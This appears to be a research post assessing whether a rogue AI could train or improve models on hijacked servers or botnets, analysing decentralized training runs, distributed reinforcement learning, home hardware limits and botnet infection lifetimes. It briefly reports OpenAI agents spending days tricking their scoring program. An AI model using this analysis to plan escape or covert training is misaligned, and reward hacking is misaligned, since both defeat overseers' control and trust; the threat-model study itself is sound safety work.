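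An earlier run with the same method also suggests that the peers had more bandwidth than the stated limits. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model with 15 peers under the same stated limits, and synchronizing took about 12 seconds. If the updates were equally compressed, the upload alone should have taken 16 seconds and the downloads another 49. With eight times the bandwidth, the two together would take about eight seconds. This explanation is a guess, because Lidin and colleagues state the limits per node. If it is right, the peers had connections that are common in datacenters but rare in homes.

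The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama-2-70B, which has almost the same number of parameters and used about 1.7 times as much computation in training. K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the open research project LLM360, scored 65.5. This is an impressive result for a run among strangers, but Llama-2-70B scored higher on five of the seven benchmarks, by more than four points on some of them.

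The lead on MMLU also came entirely from the last one percent or so of the training text, when the team switched from ordinary web pages to a higher-quality mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. The score rose from 62.5 to 67.1 during that phase. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons do not control for differences in data. The team then turned the model into a chatbot with further training outside the open network. The chatbot scored 26.3 percent on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 10.7 percent for Llama-2-70B's chat version, but it trailed K2's chat version by 15 points on grade-school word problems.

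It is reasonable to conclude that about 20 well-equipped sites can train a model roughly as good as one Meta trained at a single site in 2023. I find this more informative than the MMLU comparison because it holds across the benchmarks and does not depend on a 1.5-point lead.

### A smaller model on single graphics cards

Pluralis-8B used about a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's computation and ran on much smaller machines. Each contributor node had one graphics card and held a single stage of the model. The run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. In total, 176 operators contributed 330 nodes, with about 60 connected at any one time.

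The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second at its steady pace. The chips together, including those that Pluralis supplied, had a rated peak of about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, as much as 40 H100s. Since the run was only 63 percent as efficient as a conventional one, about 25 H100s in one room, which would fill three or four servers, would have processed the text just as fast. Using a hundred machines on several continents instead would make little sense for anyone with access to those servers.

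Avraham and colleagues judge the run by its training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The final loss was 2.41, meaning the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. They also trained on a dedicated cluster for the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps as a comparison. The loss there was only slightly lower, so unreliable machines and connections did little harm.

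However, the reference run used the same compressed signals and occasional averaging as the scattered run, so the comparison leaves out any reduction in quality from those methods. The result is also a loss figure, which cannot be compared with the MMLU scores of the other three models. Pluralis stopped the run at step 60,000 of a planned 154,900, which would have been enough for one pass through its 1.3 trillion tokens of text. The learning rate was set to decline over the full schedule and was still above 60 percent of its peak when the run ended. Models usually improve noticeably as the rate falls towards zero, so the same amount of computation could probably have produced a better model.

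The run depended more on Pluralis than the number of contributors suggests. Only the company's own machines took part in the first 5,000 steps. After that, it kept 44 nodes in the run: 8 on the first stage, 16 on the last and 4 on each of the five middle stages. Contributors could join only the middle stages. Pluralis also ran all 745 coordinating programs, which routed text through the stages. Its admission service inspected each new machine's hardware and software, assigned the machine to a stage and issued credentials that other machines would accept.

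Pluralis was supplying 92 percent of the pooled computing power around the time the run opened to outsiders, according to a copy of its public dashboard from 19 May. Its share fell as contributors joined, but it still supplied about 56 percent once the run had settled, if its middle-stage nodes had the same chips as the nodes in the first and last stages. Those two stages alone did around 45 percent of the useful computation. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes."

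Some of this dependence was Pluralis's choice. It capped the run at 60 contributors and turned away the most powerful datacenter chips to test the system on small ones. But the run also ran into the limit on how many workers can share a stage. The last stage was the slowest and held up all the others, yet the team decided not to add nodes there because it expected the resulting slowdown in learning to outweigh the gain in speed. A rogue AI with a hundred thousand weak machines would meet the same problem much sooner than one with a few hundred strong ones.

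### What "permissionless" has meant

Covenant AI and Pluralis both describe their runs as permissionless, meaning that participants do not need the organizer's personal approval. In practice, the machines have mostly been rented or professional hardware rather than ordinary people's computers.

The runs that used datacenter chips required hardware that few individuals own. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) lists several companies that contributed computing power, including Hugging Face, Arcee AI and Hyperbolic, along with about two dozen people under online nicknames. Each node had eight H100s. Covenant-72B let anyone join without approval but required even more powerful machines.

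Pluralis-8B is a harder case, because Avraham and colleagues describe its contributor nodes as predominantly consumer graphics cards. Of these nodes, 55 percent used gaming cards (the RTX 4090 and 5090), 22 percent used the L40S, a datacenter card, and 23 percent used workstation cards. But gaming cards can also be installed in rented servers, and the rest of the hardware suggests that many were. The median contributor node had 504 gigabytes of main memory, many times what a home computer has, and could download at 703 megabits per second. The share of contributors who rented their machines is uncertain because the team does not report it.

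The mix of GPUs also shifted during the run. Between late May and late June, the RTX 4090 fell from about 32 percent of the connected machines to 9 percent, while the L40S rose from 29 to 35 percent and became the most common card. L40S nodes also processed the most batches, at 108 per minute. Nodes with the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card rated almost 40 percent faster, processed 95.

Distance was probably part of the reason. Nodes with the shortest network delays completed an average of 98 batches per minute, and those with the longest completed 58. About half of the nodes with the shortest delays had an L40S card, and none of those with the longest did. The machines most like those in a datacenter therefore contributed the most, but as Avraham and colleagues warn, it is hard to separate the effect of the card from that of the connection.

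These runs are therefore better evidence about a rogue AI training on hijacked servers than about one training on infected home computers. They also relied on supporting infrastructure besides chips. Covenant-72B needed a validator and a commercial storage service, and Pluralis-8B needed dozens of machines that stayed online for 40 days. A rogue AI would have to keep equivalents running while people tried to find them.

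### Is the scale still growing?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Computation for frontier training had recently grown about fivefold a year. The largest decentralized runs still used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

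Epoch AI did not expect the faster trend to last that long. To estimate how large decentralized training runs could get, it looked at two existing networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A hundred days at that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comparable to the training of GPT-4. Bitcoin relies on about $30 billion worth of machines, buildings and power supply for its security. The same amount spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and that rapid growth could last another three to six years. It also concluded that decentralized runs would not reach the scale of frontier training this decade.

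The lower case is more optimistic than it looks, because it includes no loss from splitting one training run among so many participants. Folding@home gave its volunteers separate jobs, so their machines did not have to exchange data, and most of those machines could not have held a large model. The Bitcoin case shows how much money people will put into a decentralized network when it pays them, which is of little help to a rogue AI that has to steal its hardware.

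Epoch AI's starting point also needs correcting. It put the throughput of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a frontier datacenter. The settings that Lidin and colleagues later published imply only about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with 20 peers, nearly 4,000 times less than the datacenter. The lower figure also fits Epoch AI's forecast better, because Folding@home's peak was 30 times the lower figure but less than three times the higher one.

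Since that forecast, the runs in the table have fallen well short of the trend. If computation had kept growing 20-fold a year, a successor to Consilience would have used almost 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by August 2026. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³, and Pluralis-8B used less than INTELLECT-1 had in 2024. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, computation grew eightfold in a little over a year, which is much closer to the frontier's pace than to the earlier trend. These runs are too few to establish a new growth rate, and one large project could return growth to the earlier trend. The clearest progress has been in quality. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computation as Consilience but scored 67 percent on MMLU, while Consilience scored at chance level.

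## Is reinforcement learning easier to scatter than pretraining?

All four runs in the table trained a model from scratch. A rogue AI would not have to, because it already has a model (itself) and can download others. It could try to improve one of them with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. AI companies use this stage to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

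### Practice, score, update

In GRPO, a common method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model writes several attempts at the same problem. A program scores each attempt, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trainer, the machine or cluster that updates the weights, compares each score with the group's average, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If four of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25 (many versions also rescale these numbers). If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

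Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, and no attempt depends on another, so any number of machines can share the work. Each machine needs a copy of the current weights and sends back only text, about 40 kilobytes for an attempt of 10,000 tokens. The only large transfers are the new weights sent to the machines, which suits home connections because they usually download faster than they upload.

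The workers' weights can also be slightly out of date. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's scores rose just as they did in ordinary training, even when it learned from attempts generated with weights up to four steps old. An older version of the model can still produce a correct solution worth learning from. However, the test limited the model to 2,048 tokens of text, far less than reasoning models now generate.

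### INTELLECT-2

Jaghouar's team at Prime Intellect then used the method on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI puts the number of contributing nodes at more than 800 but doesn't say how many chips each one had. The team thanks only 18 contributors by name or nickname, so either many went unnamed or some ran dozens of machines. The company updated the model's weights on its own cluster.

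Each round used 256 problems with 16 attempts at each. The 62 gigabytes of new weights took an average of 14 minutes to reach the workers, a rate of 590 megabits per second. In the main run, the workers then needed 29 minutes to produce enough usable attempts. Together these steps took 43 minutes, or about two of the trainer's 21-minute rounds. Because the team accepted attempts generated with weights two rounds old, the trainer hardly ever had to wait.

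The workers used about 4.5 times as much computation as the trainer, according to Jaghouar and colleagues, which is surprisingly high. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so the workers would have had to generate more than 13 tokens for each one the trainer used. Part of the explanation is that the system discarded every group of attempts with identical scores. The figure may also reflect the chips' capacity rather than the operations they performed, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory. Either way, roughly four-fifths of the computing took place on scattered machines.

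Strangers ran those machines, so the team had to check that every machine had used the right model. Each worker recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state for every 32 tokens it generated. A trusted validator ran the finished text through its own copy of the model and compared the result with the fingerprints. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating, because a model can process a finished text all at once but must generate it token by token. A formula assigned the problems so that workers could not choose easy ones, and the system expelled any machine whose work failed the checks.

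Fingerprints alone are not enough to prevent cheating. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar open network for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where contributors could put the answer in the first few words of an attempt. The attempts became much shorter because the model no longer needed to reason. A rogue AI that controlled its workers' software would have less trouble with cheating, but defenders who found an infected machine could use it to send back bad data.

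INTELLECT-2 was an engineering success, but the resulting model was barely better than the one it started from:

| Benchmark | Subject | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 |

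Each year's AIME has 30 questions, so the gain of 2.2 points is less than one question. QwQ-32B had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, and Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that larger gains would take a better starting model, better data or better tasks. In their trials, QwQ-32B also became unstable sooner than another model built on the same pretrained base, and they suspect that earlier reinforcement learning makes each further round harder to keep stable. A rogue AI would face this problem with almost any good model it could get, including itself.

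### Back to a cluster

Two months later, Prime Intellect organized a larger scattered project that generated attempts without updating a model. Its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs joined over three days and produced four million attempts for a public dataset. At least 736 of the GPUs were H100s or H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) in nodes of eight, so datacenter chips probably supplied most of the computing power. The company said its next step would be another distributed reinforcement learning run.

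Its next major model, the 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3, was instead trained in a central cluster on up to 512 H200s (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). Training was still asynchronous, which also helps inside a datacenter because fast workers need not wait for the longest attempts. The model scored 88 percent on AIME 2025. On a programming benchmark, it did 8 percent better than the version trained by Z.ai, the developer of the base model. Some of that improvement came from imitating worked examples before reinforcement learning began, but the run shows that the method can improve a model much more than it did with INTELLECT-2.

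The scattered runs of 2026 have been smaller. *RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi, 2026) describes a run at Pluralis in which 14 Macs in four countries generated attempts at the task and a single B200 GPU trained the model on them. The 8.3-billion-parameter model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching 16 million research abstracts. Its success rate on unseen questions rose from 29 to 63 percent.

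The 444 training steps took about 18 hours. Even at its full rated speed, the B200 could have performed only about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time, around 1/200 of what Pluralis-8B's pretraining took. This is the best evidence so far that a rogue AI with modest hardware could teach an existing model something useful. But it covers only one narrow skill in a small model that had been bad at it, and INTELLECT-2 shows that a model that has already had this kind of training may gain much less.

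### What a weak machine can contribute

Suppose a rogue AI wanted to repeat INTELLECT-2 on home computers, with the workers' weights rounded to 4 bits each. The 32 billion parameters would take up 16 gigabytes, or 128 gigabits. A home connection would need about 21 minutes to download them at 100 megabits per second, which Miahi gives as the median speed worldwide. INTELLECT-2 produced new weights about that often, so a worker that downloaded every version in full would be downloading all the time. The 62-gigabyte version that INTELLECT-2's workers used would take 83 minutes and be about four versions old when the download finished.

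Sending only the weights that have changed makes this much easier. The trainer stores each weight precisely, while the workers use rounded copies. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so little at each step that most of them still round to the same value. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that rounding removes about 99 percent of the changes in a step, even when the copies have 16 bits per weight. In the Mac run, which used 8 bits, a typical update was 82 megabytes instead of 9 gigabytes. With a hundredfold saving, each update in the 32-billion-parameter example would be 160 megabytes and take 13 seconds to download. A worker would need the full 21-minute download only when it joined or returned after a long absence.

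The drawback of rounding is that the workers no longer run quite the same model as the trainer. Miahi compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the same tokens. For 6.5 percent of tokens, the ratio fell outside the range that standard training allows, compared with 3.1 percent when both jobs ran on one B200 at 16 bits. The Mac run stayed stable with a filter that ignored updates from the worst mismatches. Rounding to 4 bits would probably increase the mismatch, but neither INTELLECT-2 nor the Mac run tested it.

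Memory use is harder to reduce. Each worker must hold the whole model in memory, plus working data for every attempt in progress. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* launch post gives four RTX 3090 gaming cards as an example of sufficient hardware. Together they have 96 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Miahi's laptop, with 18 gigabytes, could run only eight attempts at once with the much smaller 8.3-billion-parameter model, and crashed when he tried 16.

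Several machines can each run part of a model, as some did in SYNTHETIC-2, but then every token has to pass through all of them. If four homes form a chain with a 50-millisecond delay on each link, they can add at most five tokens per second to an attempt, so a 10,000-token attempt takes more than half an hour. The chain can stay busy by working on many attempts at once, but each one still arrives late.

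Long attempts are slow on a single weak machine as well. One of the better Macs generated 12.5 tokens per second for each attempt when it worked on 16 at once, and 3.3 when it worked on 128. A 10,000-token attempt would take about 13 minutes at the first speed and 50 at the second. The model in that run uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of them would be many times slower. Miahi discarded attempts that were more than three model versions old, so a slow machine could lose most of its work.

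Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DORA* that the longest attempts are often the most valuable for training. Prime Intellect gave weaker machines smaller thinking budgets, meaning fewer tokens per attempt, which keeps them useful but leaves the hardest problems to the strongest machines. Developers who spread this work across datacenters have much better connections than home users. The clusters in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) share a dedicated link of 20 gigabits per second, 200 times the median home speed, and all the training still takes place on one type of chip.

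### The trainer still needs a good home

INTELLECT-2 and the Mac run both relied on a stable, trusted trainer. Training takes much more memory than inference, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so a single server might be just enough if the attempts were not too long. That server is far less hardware than Covenant-72B needed.

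The trainer also limits how many workers are useful. Miahi stopped at 14 Macs because they produced as much as one B200 could use. At that ratio, 100,000 similar machines would need about 7,000 B200s to train on their output, and anyone with that many B200s would have little need for the Macs. Harder problems take more attempts for each success, so each trainer can use more workers. But harder problems also tend to need longer attempts, which weak machines handle worst.

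Losing the trainer would not necessarily end the run. The workers hold recent copies of the weights, but these are rounded, so the rogue AI would have to keep a precise backup elsewhere. It would also need replacements for the services that register machines and hand out work, which Jaghouar and colleagues describe as potential single points of failure in their own system.

Researchers are trying to reduce the dependence on a central trainer. Miahi and Belilovsky combined their method with DiLoCo so that several trainers could work at different sites, and matched DiLoCo's results on mathematics problems with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Gensyn's *SAPO, Efficient LM Post-Training with Collective RL* describes a network with no central trainer, in which each node trains its own model and shares its attempts as text. This removes the need to transfer weights, but each node needs enough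 memory to train, and the network produces many different models instead of one strong one.

### Tasks and scoring

On hardware alone, reinforcement learning is clearly more plausible for a rogue AI than pretraining, because it starts from a capable model, needs less computation, and lets most of the machines join and leave during training. The harder part may be finding tasks worth training on and a reliable way to score the results.

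INTELLECT-2 used 285,000 mathematics and programming problems, and choosing among them mattered a great deal. In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, scores hardly improved until the team removed the problems that were too easy or too hard, keeping those the model solved in one to four of eight attempts. The problems must get harder as the model improves, so the selection has to be repeated.

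Scoring can go wrong even when the answers are easy to check. Jaghouar and colleagues gave no partial credit for programs that passed only some of their tests, because a model might learn to pass those tests without solving the problem. In an early version of the Mac run, the model stopped searching the research papers because guessing from memory earned the same reward in fewer turns. Miahi fixed this mainly by having three-quarters of the training questions require a search. A rogue AI would have to notice such failures itself. Capable models do look for these shortcuts, as the OpenAI agents did in July 2026 when they spent days tricking their scoring program.

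A rogue AI could train some skills using tasks and scoring programs that others have published. Prime Intellect has released its own, including ones for software engineering and online research, and a capable system could write more. The skills that METR found weakest in AI companies' internal agents, such as stealth and strategic judgment, are much harder to practice this way. There is no answer key for whether a plan will keep a system hidden for six months, and testing the plan could get the system caught.

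## Could home computers hold and train a large model?

In the reinforcement learning runs, one well-equipped trainer updated the weights instead of the scattered machines. A rogue AI with only home computers would have to split that work among them too. Each computer would need enough memory for its part of the model and for the extra data that training produces.

### What fits on a graphics card

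Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter with ordinary mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers but keeps a more precise copy of the weights. The 16-bit weight and its gradient take two bytes each, and the precise copy takes four. Adam, the most common optimizer, also stores two running averages computed from past gradients, at four bytes each. A 24-gigabyte card can therefore train at most 1.5 billion parameters, and an 8-gigabyte card at most 0.5 billion. Activations also take up memory, so the real limits are lower.

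| Graphics memory | Parameters it can train | Cards to hold Pluralis-8B | Cards to hold Covenant-72B | Share of Steam computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 0.5 billion | 18 | 146 | 35.0% |
| 12 GB | 0.75 billion | 12 | 97 | 20.8% |
| 16 GB | 1 billion | 9 | 73 | 17.1% |
| 24 GB | 1.5 billion | 6 | 49 | 2.3% |
| 32 GB | 2 billion | 5 | 37 | 0.6% (2025) |

The last column comes from the monthly hardware survey of Steam, an online games store. The November 2026 figures are from a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). That report gives no share for 32-gigabyte cards, so their row uses the survey's results page from a year earlier, Steam (2025).

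At these sizes, a home computer could hold a full replica of only a very small model, and anything larger would need pipeline parallelism.

Moving data to the computer's main memory (RAM) lets the card train a larger model. Avraham and colleagues kept the precise weights and Adam's averages in RAM and ran the optimizer on the ordinary processor. If that leaves four bytes per parameter on the card, an 8-gigabyte card could hold 2 billion parameters, with no room for activations. The other 12 bytes per parameter would fill 24 gigabytes of RAM, more than most home computers have.

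In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis is more optimistic. He argues that consumer cards can hold most individual layers of even large models, and puts one layer of Llama 3 70B at about 2 gigabytes. But that figure covers only the 16-bit weights. Training the layer in the ordinary way takes eight times as much memory, or about 16 gigabytes, so an 8-gigabyte card could do it only by keeping some of the data in the computer's RAM. Long points out that a card can also work through a layer in pieces, which saves memory but takes longer.

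Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so a replica with one layer per computer would need a chain of 80 computers. If the data returned to the coordinating program after every stage, as in Pluralis's system, each batch would make 160 round trips (80 forward and 80 back). At 80 milliseconds per round trip, the delay would be about 13 seconds. The computers can work on other batches in the meantime, so the delay does not rule out the arrangement, but many more batches would have to be in progress at once, with more coordinating programs to track them.

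Long's best example of capable home hardware is Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip whose CPU and GPU share up to 128 gigabytes of memory. By the same calculation, that is enough memory to train an 8-billion-parameter model on one machine. But laptops with this chip are expensive, and Macs make up only 2 percent of the computers in Steam's survey.

### Who could have joined Pluralis-8B?

Pluralis-8B is the best available guide to what a pipeline of small machines requires. Contributors needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a download speed of 200 megabits per second, with a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.

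The RAM requirement excludes the most people. In November 2026, 41 percent of the computers in Steam's survey had 16 gigabytes and another 37 percent had 32. A year earlier, 0.63 percent had more than 64 gigabytes, and 2.8 percent had a 24- or 32-gigabyte graphics card. The share of gaming PCs that meet both requirements could range from 0.02 percent, if the two are unrelated, to about 0.6 percent, if everyone with that much RAM also has a large enough card. People who buy one expensive part tend to buy the other, so the true share is probably nearer the top of that range. Internet speed lowers it further, because the median download speed worldwide is about half of what Pluralis required. A reasonable guess is that one gaming PC in a thousand meets all the requirements.

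At that rate, Pluralis would have to screen about 60,000 gaming PCs to find 60 that could fill its contributor places. The 60 machines that joined had a combined rated speed of about that of 18 H100s.

The survey is too rough to support anything more exact. Taking part is optional, as Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026) notes, and the mix of participants changes from month to month. The share of computers with 32 gigabytes of RAM rose by almost five percentage points in September 2026 and fell by just over five in October, probably because unusually many Chinese players took part in September. The share with 24-gigabyte cards fell from 5.4 to 2.3 percent in November, which is too large a drop for one month to be explained by owners getting rid of their cards.

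Graphics memory is also hard to measure. Valve admitted early in 2026 that its software had misreported the memory of some cards, according to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings* (2026). HotHardware's *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* suggests that the 16-gigabyte group includes many computers that have no separate graphics card and use ordinary RAM instead. The names of the cards are more reliable. In November 2025, the four most common models with at least 24 gigabytes (the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX) were in 2.1 percent of computers, which supports the lower figure.

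Infected machines are likely to be worse than any of these. Steam's survey covers people who play computer games, many of whom bought a graphics card for the purpose. Botnets also include office computers with no separate graphics card, and some consist mainly of routers, cameras and television boxes that could not train anything. A botnet made up mostly of gamers' computers would be closer to Steam's sample, but a mixed botnet of 60,000 machines would probably include far fewer than 60 that met Pluralis's requirements.

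Some of those requirements look higher than necessary. In each round of averaging, a contributor sent about 1,450 megabits, which was 5 percent of its stage's weights at 32 bits each, so a stage had about 0.9 billion parameters. The full-precision weights, Adam's running averages, the gradients and a working copy for the averaging would take roughly 18 gigabytes of RAM. Avraham and colleagues do not explain why they asked for 80 gigabytes, and more memory-efficient software could probably run with much less.

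If the RAM requirement fell to 32 gigabytes, graphics memory would become the main obstacle, and 2 or 3 percent of gaming PCs might meet the requirements. If 8-gigabyte cards were also enough, between two-thirds and three-quarters of gaming PCs would have enough graphics memory. Pluralis has shown only that a system works with 24-gigabyte cards, so estimates of what a botnet could contribute depend heavily on whether anyone can build one that works with 8-gigabyte cards.

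### Home uploads

Home connections usually upload more slowly than they download, and training depends most on upload speed. Ookla, which runs Speedtest, put average upload speeds in April 2026 at 57 megabits per second in the United States and 47 in China. Pluralis's planning estimate was at least 113 megabits per second.

That estimate was deliberately cautious. It assumed that a contributor would process three batches per second in each direction and finish its share of the averaging in ten seconds. In the actual run, contributors completed about 80 batches per minute in each direction. With Pluralis's hundredfold compression, each batch's results come to about 6.7 megabits, so the steady upload was about 18 megabits per second. The average American home connection would have 39 megabits per second left for averaging and could send its 1,450 megabits in 37 seconds. The average Chinese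 connection would need 50 seconds, and the system allowed 150.

Pluralis's simulations had higher failure rates at 50 and 100 megabits per second, which suggests that real connections would have more trouble than this. The simulations also left out the sudden interruptions of a real home network, because the contributors sat in one datacenter with artificially slowed connections. However, the team counted a round as failed if any data was missing, and on average nearly all of it arrived even at 50 megabits per second. Average home uploads therefore look borderline for a model of this size, and connections well below average look too slow.

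### Fast and slow machines together

Home computers also differ greatly in speed. A pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage, but a slow machine delays the pipeline less if faster machines share its stage, because the coordinating programs can send the slow machine less work.

Pluralis's coordinating programs continuously divide batches among the machines in a stage according to their speed. Suppose one machine can process ten batches per minute and another can process one. If they received equal shares, the fast machine would spend most of its time waiting and the pair would finish two batches per minute. If the fast machine receives ten of every 11 batches, they finish 11 per minute. To divide the work this way, the programs keep a running total of the work sent to each machine, count each batch as more work for a slower machine, and send the next batch to the machine with the lowest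 total. When a machine's measured speed changes, they adjust how much each batch adds to its total.

The system sends sequences one at a time, and each machine batches as many as its memory allows. A training step ends when the machines in a stage have together processed 2,048 sequences, however they divided them. When the machines average their weights, each machine's weights count in proportion to the number of sequences it processed.

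A batch that goes through a slow machine on the forward pass cannot easily avoid it on the backward pass. The machines' weights drift apart between rounds of averaging, so a different machine would compute the gradient from slightly different weights. When Avraham and colleagues let any available machine handle the backward pass in a test, the training loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps, which is a large difference. Slow connections also delayed the averaging. After outsiders joined Pluralis-8B, averaging took up to eight times as long in the middle stages, although it ran in the background.

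The team tested larger differences between workers on a model with one billion parameters. It divided the model into four stages with up to 16 workers each and added groups of slower workers to the two middle stages. The slowest regular group processed about a tenth as much as the busiest worker in its stage. Training loss stayed close to that of a run with equal workers, none of which dropped out. The team then added 36 workers with network delays of 80 milliseconds. Some rounds of averaging took more than four and a half minutes, and seven of the 36 dropped out after repeated failures. The model learned more slowly for a while, then recovered.

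This is good evidence that a run can tolerate workers that contribute a tenth as much as others. It is much weaker evidence about mixed hardware, because every worker in the test had the same card, an L40S with 48 gigabytes of memory. None was short of memory or had a weak chip. The team created the differences between workers by changing their network connections. The slowest regular group had the most bandwidth, at 550 megabits per second, but a 35-millisecond delay slowed it down.

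Each middle stage also kept eight steady workers throughout, so it could function without the slow ones. In a botnet, most of the machines in every stage might be slow. The range of speeds would also be wider than ten to one. Steam's 2025 results include the RTX 5090, among the fastest gaming cards ever sold, but the GTX 1650, an older card without the specialized circuits that speed up AI training, was eight times as common. A rogue AI could leave out the weakest machines, but it would then have fewer.

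### What Pluralis did not test

No machine with an 8-gigabyte card took part in Pluralis-8B. By the earlier calculation, the weights and gradients of one middle stage would take between 3.6 and 7.2 gigabytes, depending on their precision, and activations would add more. An 8-gigabyte card might just hold a stage at the lower end of that range. Smaller stages would fit more easily, but each would compute for less time and send just as much data, so the chips would spend more time waiting. Among Pluralis's middle-stage machines, those with fast chips and slow connections spent 1.5 to 1.9 times as long waiting for data as computing.

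The last stage would be harder still, because it scores every possible next token and Pluralis-8B's vocabulary has 128,256 of them. The weights for this step alone include about 660 million parameters and need 10.5 gigabytes of memory to train in the ordinary way. The scores for one sequence of 4,096 tokens take up another 2.1 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Pluralis ran this stage itself. A rogue AI would need either some powerful machines for it or software that divides the step further.

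Home routers are another untested obstacle. Pluralis's workers had to accept incoming connections from the coordinating programs, and the admission service rejected machines behind a closed port or firewall. Most home routers block incoming connections unless the owner changes a setting. Pluralis's contributors were willing to change it, but the owner of an infected computer would not know to do so. Home computers could instead open every connection themselves, but the machines at the other end would still have to be reachable. Pluralis did not try this with thousands of home connections.

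The team also did not study computers that their owners were using. Long argues that it hardly matters if each chip is often idle, since people could use their computers for everyday tasks during training. This is partly right, because the chips in Pluralis-8B's middle stages were busy only 42 to 50 percent of the time. But the weights have to stay in memory even when the chip is idle, and a modern game can fill most of an 8-gigabyte graphics card. One of Pluralis's middle stages also needs 18 gigabytes of RAM. That would not fit on a computer with 16 gigabytes, the most common amount in Steam's survey, and would take more than half of the RAM on a computer with 32. The training program would have to stop whenever the owner needed the machine, or slow it down enough for the owner to notice.

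## Would infected machines stay available long enough?

Pluralis-8B took 40 days to train, and Covenant-72B took about three months. A botnet is a set of infected machines controlled by someone other than their owners. It could support a run that long only if its machines stayed infected, were switched on and idle for much of the day, and remained under the same operator's control. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A laptop may stay infected for years but be switched on for only an hour a day, and defenders can cut an operator off from a million machines without removing the malware from any of them.

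### How long infections last

The best long-term measurement comes from Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. Defenders took over its control channel the following year, and the attackers abandoned the worm. The infected machines kept contacting the defenders' servers, which let researchers track the decline. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the takeover. A forum thread, *vintage botnets* (pewpewpew, 2015), quotes the paper's median rate of decline, which works out to 37 percent fewer infected machines after one year. At that rate, the average infection lasts just over two years.

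A botnet used for training would probably lose machines faster than an abandoned worm, because training would keep the graphics card busy for hours, while an abandoned worm gives owners little reason to suspect anything. The researchers also suggested that some of the decline came from people upgrading or replacing their computers, which would mean few owners had noticed the worm.

Infections by Torpig, a botnet that stole banking details, seem to have been much shorter. Security researchers controlled it for ten days in early 2009 and counted 182,800 infected machines, about 49,300 of them newly infected. If the botnet's size was steady, it had about 133,500 machines at any time and replaced about 4,900 a day, so the average infection lasted about four weeks. If the botnet was growing, infections lasted longer.

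Both measurements are old, and neither botnet was doing anything like training a model. There is newer evidence of long infections from the Mozi botnet, much of which was still active nearly two years after its takedown, but it consisted of routers and other small devices that could not train a model.

### Addresses and machines

Reports of a botnet's size often count internet addresses, which can greatly outnumber the infected machines. Internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses, so one infected computer may appear under many. TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at NDSS 2023* gives an example in which addresses change every day, so seven addresses seen over seven days probably belong to one machine.

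The Torpig botnet allowed a direct comparison of IP addresses and machines because each infected machine also reported an identifier based on its hardware. The 182,800 machines used 1,247,642 addresses in ten days, almost seven each, and one machine used 694. There were about three addresses per machine in the United States and 13 in Germany, so counting addresses would also have misstated where the machines were. The error grew with time because new addresses kept appearing at a steady rate, while three-quarters of the machines had appeared within the first 48 hours.

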